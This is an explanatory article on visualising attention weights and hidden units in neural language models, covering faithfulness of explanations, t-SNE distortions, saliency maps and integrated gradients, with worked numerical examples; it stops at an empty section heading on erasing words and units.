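# Visualising attention and hidden units in neural language models: what the pictures show and what they do not

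## Hidden units, attention weights and what it means to explain a decision

Neural language models turn text into long lists of numbers, transform those lists through many steps of arithmetic, and use the result to predict something, such as the next word, a translation, or a label like "positive review". Training determines the values of the model's parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers used in this arithmetic, but no one specifies what any intermediate number should stand for. Researchers therefore draw the intermediate numbers and look for something recognisable in them. One common kind of picture is a grid coloured by these numbers. Another uses lines or shaded squares to show how much weight the network gives each word when it combines information from several words.

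Hidden-unit grids and attention pictures both predate today's large models. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) traces the grids to Jeffrey Elman's small networks of around 1990, and the attention pictures to a 2014 translation system, where they showed which English words lined up with which French ones. It also notes that visualisations are hard to evaluate and that researchers often stop at a few examples.

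### From words to hidden units

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. It multiplies these vectors by matrices of parameters and applies a simple non-linear function to the results, producing new vectors. Each entry in these intermediate vectors is a hidden unit, or neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. A recurrent network handles one token at a time. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the hidden vector at step $t$ as $h_t = g(Uh_{t-1} + Wx_t)$, where $x_t$ is the current token's vector, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden vector, $U$ and $W$ are parameter matrices and $g$ is the non-linear function. All the information the network keeps about earlier tokens has to pass through $h_{t-1}$.

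In practice these networks tend to lose distant information. In "The flights the airline was canceling were full", the verb "were" depends on "flights", but the singular "airline" is nearer. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector as a store. It also adds gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other vectors entry by entry. One gate scales down what the store holds, another controls what enters it, and a third controls how much of it reaches the hidden vector. A bidirectional LSTM runs one network from the left and another from the right and joins their hidden vectors, so the vector at each word's position depends on the whole sentence. Such a vector is called a contextualised representation. It makes word-by-word pictures awkward to read, because each coloured square is labelled with a single word even though its numbers also depend on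 the other words.

### Attention as a weighted average

Attention originated in machine translation. In early neural translation systems, one recurrent network encoded the source sentence in its last hidden vector, and a second network produced the translation from that vector alone. With attention, the second network instead uses a weighted average of the hidden vectors at all source positions, and it computes new weights for each word it produces. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrent network and kept the averaging. Their design, the transformer, is now the standard architecture for large language models.

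A transformer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it compares that position's query with the key at every position $j$ by a dot product (multiply matching entries, add up). It divides each score by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a query or key, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that sum to one. Those shares are the attention weights. The output is the average of the value vectors under those weights:

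$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Vaswani and colleagues write the same computation for all positions at once as $\text{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})V$. They divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$. They suspected that large scores would push the softmax into regions where the gradient is almost zero.

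Suppose a model is updating the third of the three tokens "the river flooded". The numbers in this example are made up, and the vectors are much shorter than real ones. The query for "flooded" is (2, 0, 1, 1), so $d_k$ is 4 and the model divides each score by $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
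| the | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (4, 0) | (0.98, 0) |
| river | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (0, 2) | (0, 1.33) |
| flooded | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (2, 2) | (0.18, 0.18) |

The exponentials add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. Adding the last column gives the averaged vector, (1.16, 1.51). A heatmap would show only the three weights, with "river" dark, "the" pale and "flooded" nearly white. Yet "the" contributes most of the averaged vector's first entry (0.98 of 1.16), because its value vector is large there.

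An attention head is one computation of this sort, with its own three matrices, and its attention pattern is the full table of weights it produces on one input. A transformer layer runs several heads in parallel, joins their outputs, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the vector already at that position. A feedforward network then processes each position separately. The entries of its inner vector are also hidden units that can be plotted. In the original transformer, this inner vector had 2,048 entries per position, while the position vectors had 512. Jurafsky and Martin write in the 2025 draft of their textbook that current models stack 12 to 96 or more layers.

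Transformers come in two main styles. In BERT, which Google released in 2018, every position averages over the whole input. BERT is trained to fill in missing words, and people use it to classify or label text rather than write it. Jurafsky and Martin note that the original BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 144 attention patterns for a single sentence. Jesse Vig designed his 2019 drawing tool partly to make that many patterns viewable. GPT-style models predict the next token, so each position must not draw on later ones. These models set the score of every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero, so the attention pattern is a triangle. In the example above, "flooded" could draw on all three tokens, but "the" could draw only on itself, with a weight of exactly 1.

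### Three claims a picture may support

The modest claim is that a quantity had a certain value, for example that this head's attention weight on "river" was 0.665 for this input. If the software works, the picture is enough to establish this claim.

A stronger claim is that some information is present in the model. Someone might notice that a hidden unit's activation rises steadily from the start of a sentence to its end, and conclude that the network encodes word position. To check claims like this, researchers commonly train a small classifier to predict the property from the activations. High accuracy means the information can be extracted from the activations.

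The strongest claim about these pictures is that they show why the model gave a particular output. In *Explainability for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) distinguish local explanations, which account for a single prediction, from global explanations, which describe what the model's components encode in general.

Showing that a model encodes information does not establish that the model uses it. Belinkov and Glass cite a 2017 study of translation in which a classifier could read the correct tense from the encoded source sentence about 90% of the time, while the finished translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time. The researchers concluded that some of the information is lost on the way to the output. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model uses everything a classifier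 can extract. Belinkov and Glass complain more broadly that most analysis of this kind finds correlations between network components and linguistic properties without establishing whether the property, as encoded, affects what the system does.

The usual remedy is an intervention, which changes the quantity inside the running model to test whether the output changes as it should if the explanation is correct. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, take their standard example from work at Anthropic, where researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the answer "Austin" appeared. That activation alone supported only a hypothesis about how the model reached the answer. The researchers confirmed it by suppressing the Texas feature and substituting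 one for California, which changed the answer to "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld note that this evidence is still limited because the features belonged to a more readable substitute network trained to imitate the original, although the effect appeared in the original model's own output.

Šekrst and Geld mainly criticise a newer technique, the natural language autoencoder, which has no such check built in. It turns an activation into an English description, and a second network tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. On recent Claude models, the rebuilt vectors capture roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals. Šekrst and Geld argue that successful rebuilding shows that the description identifies the activation, but that a description can do this and still be wrong about what the activation does. Their argument is convincing, but it covers only what the reconstruction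 score proves by itself. Anthropic's researchers also supported their case studies by other means, including interventions.

People have been more tempted to treat attention weights as explanations of a model's decisions than most other quantities, because the weights are non-negative, sum to one, attach to words, and are used in the model's computation. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention might, as a "side benefit", make models more interpretable, and reported that many heads seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of sentences. Researchers later disputed whether attention explains predictions, and Zhao and colleagues thought the dispute had persisted because there were no agreed criteria for judging explanations.

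### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) tried to supply the missing criteria, or at least to distinguish two that people confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. If engineers train a second network on human-written explanations and have it write a paragraph of reasons for each of the model's outputs, the paragraphs may be very plausible, but nothing ties them to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation.

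An explanation can help people make better decisions without showing them how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that explains its outputs with a heatmap over the input text. When the output is correct, the heatmap highlights random content words. When the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find the content-word heatmaps more convincing, trust the system more when they see them, and so perform better at their task. The heatmaps help users judge whether the model is right, even though the highlighted words had no bearing on its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the example is extreme, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will produce some of the same effect.

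Asking people to rate explanations fails for a related reason. To tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings, they would have to know those workings already, and would not need the explanation. Comparison with human-made answers has the same weakness. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes HateExplain, a hate-speech dataset whose annotators highlighted the text that justified their judgements, and correctly lists it as a test of plausibility. If a model reached the right label through a spurious cue, its heatmap should highlight that cue, but would then score badly against the annotators' highlights. Wrong predictions need explaining too, and a human account of the right answer is of little help with those.

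Jacovi and Goldberg overstate one point, because a researcher who deliberately builds a model around a known rule does have a right answer to compare explanations with. But that comparison depends on knowing how the model was built, and a reader's sense that a heatmap looks reasonable adds nothing to it.

### Three assumptions beneath the tests

Because human judgement is ruled out, researchers have devised indirect tests. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind these tests, which they present as descriptions of practice without endorsing them.

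The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it produces different heatmaps for two sentiment classifiers that agree on every review. The assumption also implies that an explanation that can itself make predictions, such as a small decision tree, is a poor account of the model if its predictions differ from the model's. The assumption is doubtful in general, because two programs can sort every list identically using different procedures, and faithful explanations of them should differ.

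Under the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If changing "film" to "movie" in a review leaves the model's verdict the same, the heatmap should stay the same too. The assumption is better for refuting a method than for confirming one, because one bad pair of inputs is enough to refute it, while confirmation would take a very large number of good pairs. It is also hard to apply to language, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount in the way a photograph can be brightened by one per cent. The 2019 experiments on attention depended partly on the choice between these first two assumptions, with critics of attention relying on the prediction assumption and their opponents more on the model assumption.

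Heatmaps rely on the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others to the model's reasoning and that their contributions are independent. If a heatmap marks "dreadful" as decisive and "the" as irrelevant, deleting "dreadful" should change the prediction and deleting "the" should not. Tests of this kind are called erasure. Two standard scores refine them. Comprehensiveness measures how far the prediction moves when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency measures how well it holds up when only those words remain. Independence is the weak part of the assumption, because in a phrase like "not bad" neither word's contribution can be stated without mentioning the other. Zhao and colleagues add that deletion tends to create inputs unlike anything in the training data, and that some models stay confident even when the remaining words are nonsense.

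These tests are still used. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) lists consistency across models, consistency across inputs, comprehensiveness and sufficiency among the current measures of faithfulness. These four measures correspond closely to the three assumptions.

### Faithfulness by degree

By 2020, researchers mostly used the assumptions to find a counter-example and declare a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this was a dead end, and called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will diverge from what the model did on some inputs, and a determined critic will find them. If one divergence is enough to reject a method, every method fails, and researchers learn nothing about which to use.

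They propose asking how faithful a method is, and where. Researchers could compare models and tasks, since a heatmap method might be good enough for the sentiment of film reviews but useless for question answering. They could also compare regions of the input, so that a user could trust the explanation of one particular decision without trusting the method everywhere. The argument seems sound as far as it goes. Even if an explanation must diverge from the model on some inputs, anyone relying on a picture needs to know whether that happens for one input in ten thousand or one in two.

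Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal definition of the scale as a challenge to the field. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis with faithfulness as a core theme, describes the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of the process, and the conclusions drawn from them can vary across tasks and models. A good faithfulness score for an attention map on one classifier is therefore weak evidence that attention maps are faithful on another.

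## Plotting the values of hidden units

To make an activation plot, a researcher runs a trained model on some text, saves the hidden vectors, and gives each number a colour, typically red for one sign, blue for the other and a pale colour near zero. If the plot has a column for each word and a row for each unit, each row shows how one unit changes over the sentence. If only the final vector matters, a single strip of coloured bars is enough for a whole phrase. To study one unit, a researcher can also shade each word or character of the text by that unit's activation.

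Jeffrey Elman plotted the activations of his early networks. Belinkov and Glass note that by 1991 he had also grouped words by their hidden vectors and projected those vectors onto directions that separate, for example, singular sentences from plural ones. His networks learned from artificial sentences, so he could compare a pattern in the plot with the known grammar of each example. Researchers who plot networks trained on ordinary text usually have to guess what a pattern might correspond to.

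### Single cells in a character-level model

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, chose text with a lot of visible structure. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character, some on *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and others on the Linux kernel's source code (about 6.2 million). They then picked a cell, which is one entry in an LSTM's internal store, squashed its value into the range from −1 to 1, and coloured each character of a passage by the result.

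Some cells were easy to interpret. One cell's value was high at the start of each line and fell with every character until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an "if" statement, and another's value rose with the depth of indentation. The quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100 characters at a time. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first formed on shorter stretches of text and then generalised to longer ones.

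They also compared the LSTM's predictions with those of a 20-gram model, a table of statistics that predicts a character from the 20 before it. Line breaks in *War and Peace* come roughly every 70 characters, so the 20-gram model usually cannot tell how long the current line is. The LSTM predicted line breaks distinctly better, which suggests that it keeps track of line length somewhere. The coloured passage makes the line-length cell an obvious candidate, but does not show whether the predictions depend on that cell.

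In a blog post of May 2015, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy estimated that "about 5%" of cells behaved in interesting and interpretable ways. A large portion of the rest did nothing he could interpret. The paper gives no such figure, and the post gives no rule for deciding when a cell counts as interpretable, so the 5% is best taken as an informed impression. Karpathy called many of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy", because the network spreads its information over many units.

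### Sixty units and a few phrases

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied how a network handles composition, the building of a phrase's meaning from the meanings of its words. They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Every phrase in each sentence's grammatical tree, down to single words, has a sentiment label on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The treebank has 215,154 labelled phrases in total.

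Li and colleagues trained a standard recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, with 60 entries in each word vector and hidden vector. Each network turns a phrase into one final representation, and a softmax classifier predicts the label from that representation alone. Their accuracies on whole sentences were:

| Model | Five labels | Positive or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recurrent network | 42.9% | 85.0% |
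| LSTM | 46.9% | 87.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 48.8% | 87.8% |

Even the best of the three networks chose the wrong label out of five for about half the sentences. Li and colleagues do not report what the networks predicted for the phrases in their activation plots, which makes a plot of how a network represents "not bad" hard to interpret.

Li and colleagues' first heatmap shows the final vector of each phrase as 60 vertical bars, so readers can compare phrases with and without a modifier. Adding "a lot", "so much" or "incredibly" strengthened the values of a few units. The pattern for negation was less clear, as they acknowledge, but some units consistently changed from blue to red or the reverse, and they drew a box around these.

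That much is visible in the figure. From it, Li and colleagues infer that certain dimensions mark negation and quantification in a "surprisingly localist" way. A localist representation gives a concept its own unit, whereas a distributed one spreads it over many. The trouble is that a unit whose sign flips when "not" is added may have nothing to do with negation in particular. Here are two imaginary units:

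| Phrase | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| not good | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| bad | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| not bad | −0.2 | 0.7 |

Unit A tracks sentiment, but it would be included in the box because it changes sign between "good" and "not good". Unit B marks negation and never changes sign. A sentiment classifier must have something like unit A, in one unit or spread over several, because it has to tell "good" from "not good" using the final vector. The reversals are therefore weak evidence for units devoted to negation.

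Some units could also appear to respond consistently to "not" by chance. If "not" moved each of the 60 units up or down at random, each unit would have a one in four chance of moving in the same direction across all three pairs of phrases, so about 15 would do so. Fewer would show a clear change of colour by chance. But Li and colleagues describe the phrases in the figure only as "selected", and they do not count how many units reverse or check the boxed ones on phrases they had not already looked at.

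### Maps of phrases

Li and colleagues next used a method called t-SNE to place words and phrases on a two-dimensional map, adding some random words for comparison. "Not nice" and "not good" landed among the negative words, and so did "not bad".

t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together when it flattens long vectors onto a page. For each point $i$, it takes the distance $d_{ij}$ to every other point $j$ and turns these distances into shares $s_{ij}$ that sum to one:

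$$s_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{m \neq i} \exp(-d_{im}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Near points get large shares and distant ones get almost nothing. t-SNE sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, which is called the perplexity. t-SNE then averages each pair's shares in the two directions. It calculates similar shares for the points on the page with a different formula, and moves those points until the two sets of shares match as closely as it can make them.

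Because the method works with shares, it discards some information about distance. In particular, adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged, because each exponential in the formula is multiplied by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels from the top and bottom. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) builds its main results on this property. For example, if two groups of points have squared distances of 1 within a group and 9 between groups, points in different groups are three times as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 100 makes the squared distances 101 and 109. Points in different groups are then only about 4% further apart than points in the same group, but t-SNE still draws the same two clusters.

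Bergam and colleagues took real data on 2,638 cells from a genetics experiment and built an "impostor" dataset with much weaker clusters but an essentially indistinguishable t-SNE map. They also proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, however far away it really is. In their experiments, t-SNE often placed remote points inside a cluster. Earlier work had shown that t-SNE reliably draws clusters when the data has well-separated ones, but a clustered map does not imply that the data has well-separated clusters.

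In the map of phrases, the width of the gap between positive and negative words is therefore weak evidence of how strongly the network separates them. The claim about "not bad" is more modest, since it only concerns which group is nearer, and the impostors keep the distances in the same order. Still, a flat map can't preserve all the neighbours of 60-dimensional points. Li and colleagues could have avoided this problem by reporting the distances from "not bad" to the two groups in the original 60 dimensions. They do point out that the heatmap shows the same asymmetry, which gives the claim a little more support.

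Even if the map has the neighbours right, its most obvious feature, the position of "not good" among the negative words, is unsurprising. Training pushes the final vectors of positive and negative phrases apart so that the classifier can label them. Li and colleagues take the position of "not good" as a sign that the networks learn composition well, but a network that labels the phrase correctly will tend to put it with the negative phrases however it arrives at the label.

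The map places "not bad" near "bad", which Li and colleagues connect with markedness, the linguists' term for an imbalance between opposites. "How good was it?" is a neutral question, while "How bad was it?" suggests that it was bad, so "good" is the unmarked, default end of the scale. Negating the two words need not have equal and opposite effects, and "not bad" is fainter praise than "good". They conclude that the network does more than apply one fixed transformation for "not", and captures subtle differences between words. However, a network that simply handled "not" poorly before negative words would also place "not bad" near "bad", so the map is not enough to decide between the two explanations.

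### What "not" does when someone measures it

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo later measured the effect in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020). They trained a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, on Yelp reviews. For 100 strongly positive and 100 strongly negative words, they used derivatives to estimate how each word's contribution to the prediction changed when "not" came before it. Positive words became more negative, and negative words became strongly more positive. "Extremely" strengthened both kinds, and "the" changed almost nothing.

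So in this network at least, "not" does shift negative words in the positive direction. That is compatible with what Li and colleagues saw. In the made-up table above, "not" raises unit A from −0.7 to −0.2, but "not bad" is still nearer to "bad" than to "good". The two studies used different networks and different reviews, so the newer result can't prove that the older networks did the same, but it makes the poor-handling explanation less likely.

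The same measurements are relevant to the "localist" claim. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo searched the 10,000 most common words for those that altered how the network processed the next word, and collected the hidden vectors that followed them. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation among these vectors. Negators such as "not" and "never" lay on one side of the plane they formed, and intensifiers such as "extremely" and "very" on the other. The network's handling of modifiers is thus concentrated, as Li and colleagues suspected, but in directions, and a direction can combine small changes in every unit. Such a combination is difficult to see in a heatmap, which has one bar per unit. These directions were also not among the two along which the hidden vector varied most. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found them only because they looked for changes in the network's response to later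 words.

When they shuffled the words of each review, which breaks up phrases like "not bad" and "really awesome", the classifier's accuracy fell by only about 4%. This indicates that most of its success comes from individual words.

### Two sentences with "though"

Li and colleagues also plotted two sentences in which "though" joins clauses of opposite sentiment. One ends in "interesting" after a negative first clause, and the other in "boring" after a positive one. The plot has a column for each step of an LSTM and a row for each unit, and an extra panel shows the absolute difference between the two sentences. Many units stay close to zero throughout. The sentences differ in only a few units, and the difference fades at the last word.

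Li and colleagues draw two tentative conclusions. The first is that 60 dimensions are more than the task needs, which leaves many units "non-functional" and may explain why earlier work on the same treebank got its best results with 25 to 35. Two sentences are weak evidence for this, since a unit that is silent in both might be active in a third. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) provide better evidence in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They recorded an LSTM's hidden vectors on 1,000 Yelp reviews and found that two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation. An untrained network's vectors varied in many more directions. They report similar results for four kinds of recurrent network and three datasets, including the Stanford treebank. The task does seem to need few dimensions, but these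 are again directions, and the result doesn't show that any particular unit is idle. They also plotted every unit over the first 150 tokens of a positive and a negative document, and called the individual curves "inscrutable".

The second conclusion is about how the clauses combine. Li and colleagues consider whether the clauses cooperate, with the network retaining "though" and giving the second clause the same sentiment as the first, or compete, with the stronger one dominating. They prefer competition because the difference between the sentences shrinks at the end.

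A running total would produce the same picture, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that their networks behave much like one. Positive words move the hidden vector one way along a line, negative words move it the other way, and neutral words mostly leave it alone. Suppose "hate" counts −2, "like" +1, "interesting" +1 and "boring" −1. The total for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" goes from −2 after the first clause to −1 at the end. For "I like the movie though the plot is boring", it goes from +1 to 0. The difference between the two sentences shrinks from 3 to 1, with no contribution from "though". The shrinking difference is therefore evidence against cooperation, but not evidence for competition over plain addition.

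The running total above also applies to a second t-SNE map in the paper. Adding "although it had bad acting" or "but it is too long" to "I like the movie" moved the sentence towards the negative region, while sentences of the form "I hate X but ..." stayed very negative. Li and colleagues interpret this as another case of the asymmetry between positive and negative. But "hate" is a stronger word than "like", and comparing it with "love" would have been fairer. In the running total, "hate" outweighs a mild compliment without any special treatment of negative clauses.

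Li and colleagues call the patterns for intensifiers "suggestive" and say that their attempts touch only superficial points. In the second half of their paper, they turn to saliency, which measures how sensitive the output is to each input.

### Searching a corpus for the same pattern

A pattern seen in two sentences may be a coincidence, so it helps to look for it in many more. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, an interactive tool for doing this. They dropped the heatmaps used in their first prototype because heatmaps become unwieldy as the number of units grows, and because people judge a value less well from its colour than from its position. Heatmaps also put units next to each other, which encourages readers to see bands and blocks even though the order of the units is arbitrary. LSTMVis instead draws each unit's value as a line that rises and falls along the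 sentence.

The user selects a stretch of text, say "a little prince", and sets a threshold, say 0.3. LSTMVis finds the units whose values stay above the threshold for every word in the stretch. The user can shorten this list by raising the threshold, or by requiring the units to be below it just before or just after the stretch. LSTMVis then searches the whole corpus for other stretches in which many of the same units are on, preferring those with few additional units on, and displays the best 50. The user can colour these matches by part of speech or another annotation to see what they have in common.

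Strobelt and colleagues tried this on an LSTM with two layers and 650 hidden units, trained without grammatical labels to predict the next word of *Wall Street Journal* articles. When they selected "a very marked improvement", every match was another noun phrase, although the matches began with different words. When they selected "has invited", the beginning of a verb phrase, the matches were other verb phrases.

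This is an improvement on a pair of hand-picked sentences, because the matches come from the corpus and could have contradicted the user's guess. But the 50 best matches don't show how many noun phrases have a different pattern. Strobelt and colleagues write that the tool "cannot confirm or deny" a hypothesis of this kind, so they checked it separately. They recorded which units were on for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the corpus and projected these on-off patterns onto a plane, where the two kinds of phrase largely separated. This supports the claim that the network's activations distinguish noun phrases from verb phrases, using far more examples than anyone could inspect one at a time.

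Using the tool, Strobelt and colleagues rarely found a single unit that was readable by itself in networks trained on text. The exceptions were units for quotation marks, brackets and commas, similar to those Karpathy and colleagues had found. But in a network trained on the chords of rock and pop songs, some single units switched on at the start of a common progression and stayed on until it resolved.

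## Measuring how much a decision depends on a word or a unit

An activation plot shows a unit's value, but a unit can have a large value and no effect on the output. Saliency, an idea Li and colleagues took from research on image classifiers, comes closer to measuring importance.

### From a derivative to a heatmap

Let $e$ be the list of numbers that represents the input words, and $S_c(e)$ the network's score for the correct label $c$. This score is a complicated function of $e$, but near any particular input a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with a linear one:

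$$S_c(e) \approx w \cdot e + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e}$$

The vector $w$ has one derivative for each entry of $e$, taken at the actual input, and the constant $b$ makes the two sides equal there. The saliency of entry $i$ is $|w_i|$. A single backward pass through the network, which training already uses, computes all the derivatives.

The made-up score $S(e) = e_1^2 - 3e_2$ has derivatives 4 and −3 at the point (2, 1), so the saliencies of its two inputs are 4 and 3. The score there is 1 and $w \cdot e$ is 5, so $b$ is −4. If $e_1$ rises to 2.1, the true score is 1.41 and the approximation gives 1.4. If $e_1$ drops to 0, the true score falls by 4, but the approximation falls by 8. Saliency measures the effect of small changes, but people who look at a heatmap usually want to know about large ones, such as what the network would have done without the word.

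Taking the absolute value also discards the sign, so a heatmap gives similar colours to an entry that raises the score and one that lowers it. A related method, input × gradient, keeps the sign and multiplies each derivative by its entry, which here gives 8 and −3. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) add up these products over a word's entries to estimate how much confidence the model would lose without the word. In their experiments, the estimate picked out the same words as removing each word in turn.

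### "I hate the movie" in three networks

Li and colleagues drew saliency maps for their three sentiment classifiers, with a row for each word and a column for each of the 60 entries in its vector. For "I hate the movie", all three maps are strongest at "hate". The LSTM's map is more concentrated there than the standard recurrent network's, and the bidirectional LSTM's is almost blank elsewhere. For "I hate the movie that I saw last night", "hate" still stands out, although the standard network's map also shows high saliency for words unrelated to sentiment. Li and colleagues credit the LSTMs' gates with filtering out irrelevant words, and suggest that this sharper focus explains why LSTMs do better.

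The third sentence was "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The LSTM's map emphasises the first clause, and the bidirectional LSTM's emphasises both "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting". In the standard network's map, only the second clause has noticeable saliency, yet this network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues gave it only "though the plot is interesting", it classified the clause as positive with high confidence. The first clause must therefore have determined the negative classification, despite having no noticeable saliency in the map.

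Li and colleagues report this as a limitation and suggest that first derivatives may be too rough for highly non-linear cases. The limitation also weakens their explanation of the LSTMs' success. If a decisive clause can have near-zero saliency, a blank map around "hate" doesn't show that the bidirectional LSTM filtered the other words out. The plots also use derivatives of the training loss, which flattens out as the network becomes more confident in the correct label, so more confident networks tend to have smaller saliencies overall.

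### How a decisive clause can have a derivative of zero

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give an example of this problem, the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $f$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower $f$ from 1 to 0.

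The same function can model the film review. Let $x$ be the strength of the complaint in the first clause, $y$ the strength of the praise in the second, and $F = f(x) - 0.3y$ the score for "negative". With $x = 2$ and $y = 1$, the score is 0.7, so the verdict is negative. The saliency is 0 for $x$ and 0.3 for $y$. Without the first clause, the score would be −0.3 and the verdict positive. This matches what Li and colleagues saw. The hidden units of their standard network pass through tanh, a function whose output flattens in a similar way near −1 and 1, so saturation is a plausible cause, though they did not test for it.

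Sundararajan and colleagues respond with a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and averages the derivatives along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the film example the baseline is (0, 0). The derivative with respect to $x$ is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the first clause a score of 1. The second clause gets −0.3. The two scores add up to 0.7, which is exactly the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. This property, called completeness, always holds for integrated gradients, so the scores account for the whole change in the output, which the saliency map failed to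 do. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

The shares still depend on the choice of path. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole change to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path. An older method from economics raises the inputs one at a time, averages over the possible orders, and gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They prove that integrated gradients is the only method of its class to satisfy a list of reasonable axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs take the class of methods and the path as given. With text, the path is also odd, because the baseline is usually a vector of zeros and the points between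 it and the vector for "hate" do not represent any word.

One of the axioms of integrated gradients requires two networks with identical outputs on every input to receive identical attributions, which is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's model assumption. The method therefore cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same answers in different ways.

### Two other maps

Li and colleagues also applied saliency to an autoencoder, a pair of LSTMs that encode a sentence and then reproduce it word by word. They trained it on 4 million English sentences. Each row of the saliency map shows how strongly one output word depends on each input word and each word already written. When the network is about to write "hate", saliency is high around "hate" in the input, and the same is true of "movie" and "plot". The map therefore shows a rough alignment between input and output words, which the network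 was not given.

Towards the end of the sentence, the saliency shifts from the input to the words already written. When the network writes "boring", the preceding "plot" and "is" have higher saliency than "boring" in the input. Li and colleagues conclude that the network increasingly acts as an ordinary language model, predicting from its own output. That may be partly right, but "the plot is" could continue in hundreds of ways. If the network reproduced "boring" correctly, it must have got the word from the input, so the map may again show a small derivative where the contribution was large.

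The last measure from Li and colleagues uses no derivatives. They average the word vectors in a sentence and score each word by the squared difference between its vector and that average, entry by entry. If the network learns its word vectors from scratch, training should push important words away from the rest, and in their examples sentiment words do stand out. They note that the measure is useless with ready-made word vectors and may not capture how words combine. It can't capture this, because word order doesn't affect the scores. Each word gets the same score in "good, not bad" as in "bad, not good". The measure also doesn't use the network's output, so it can't explain a particular decision.

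### Erasing words and units

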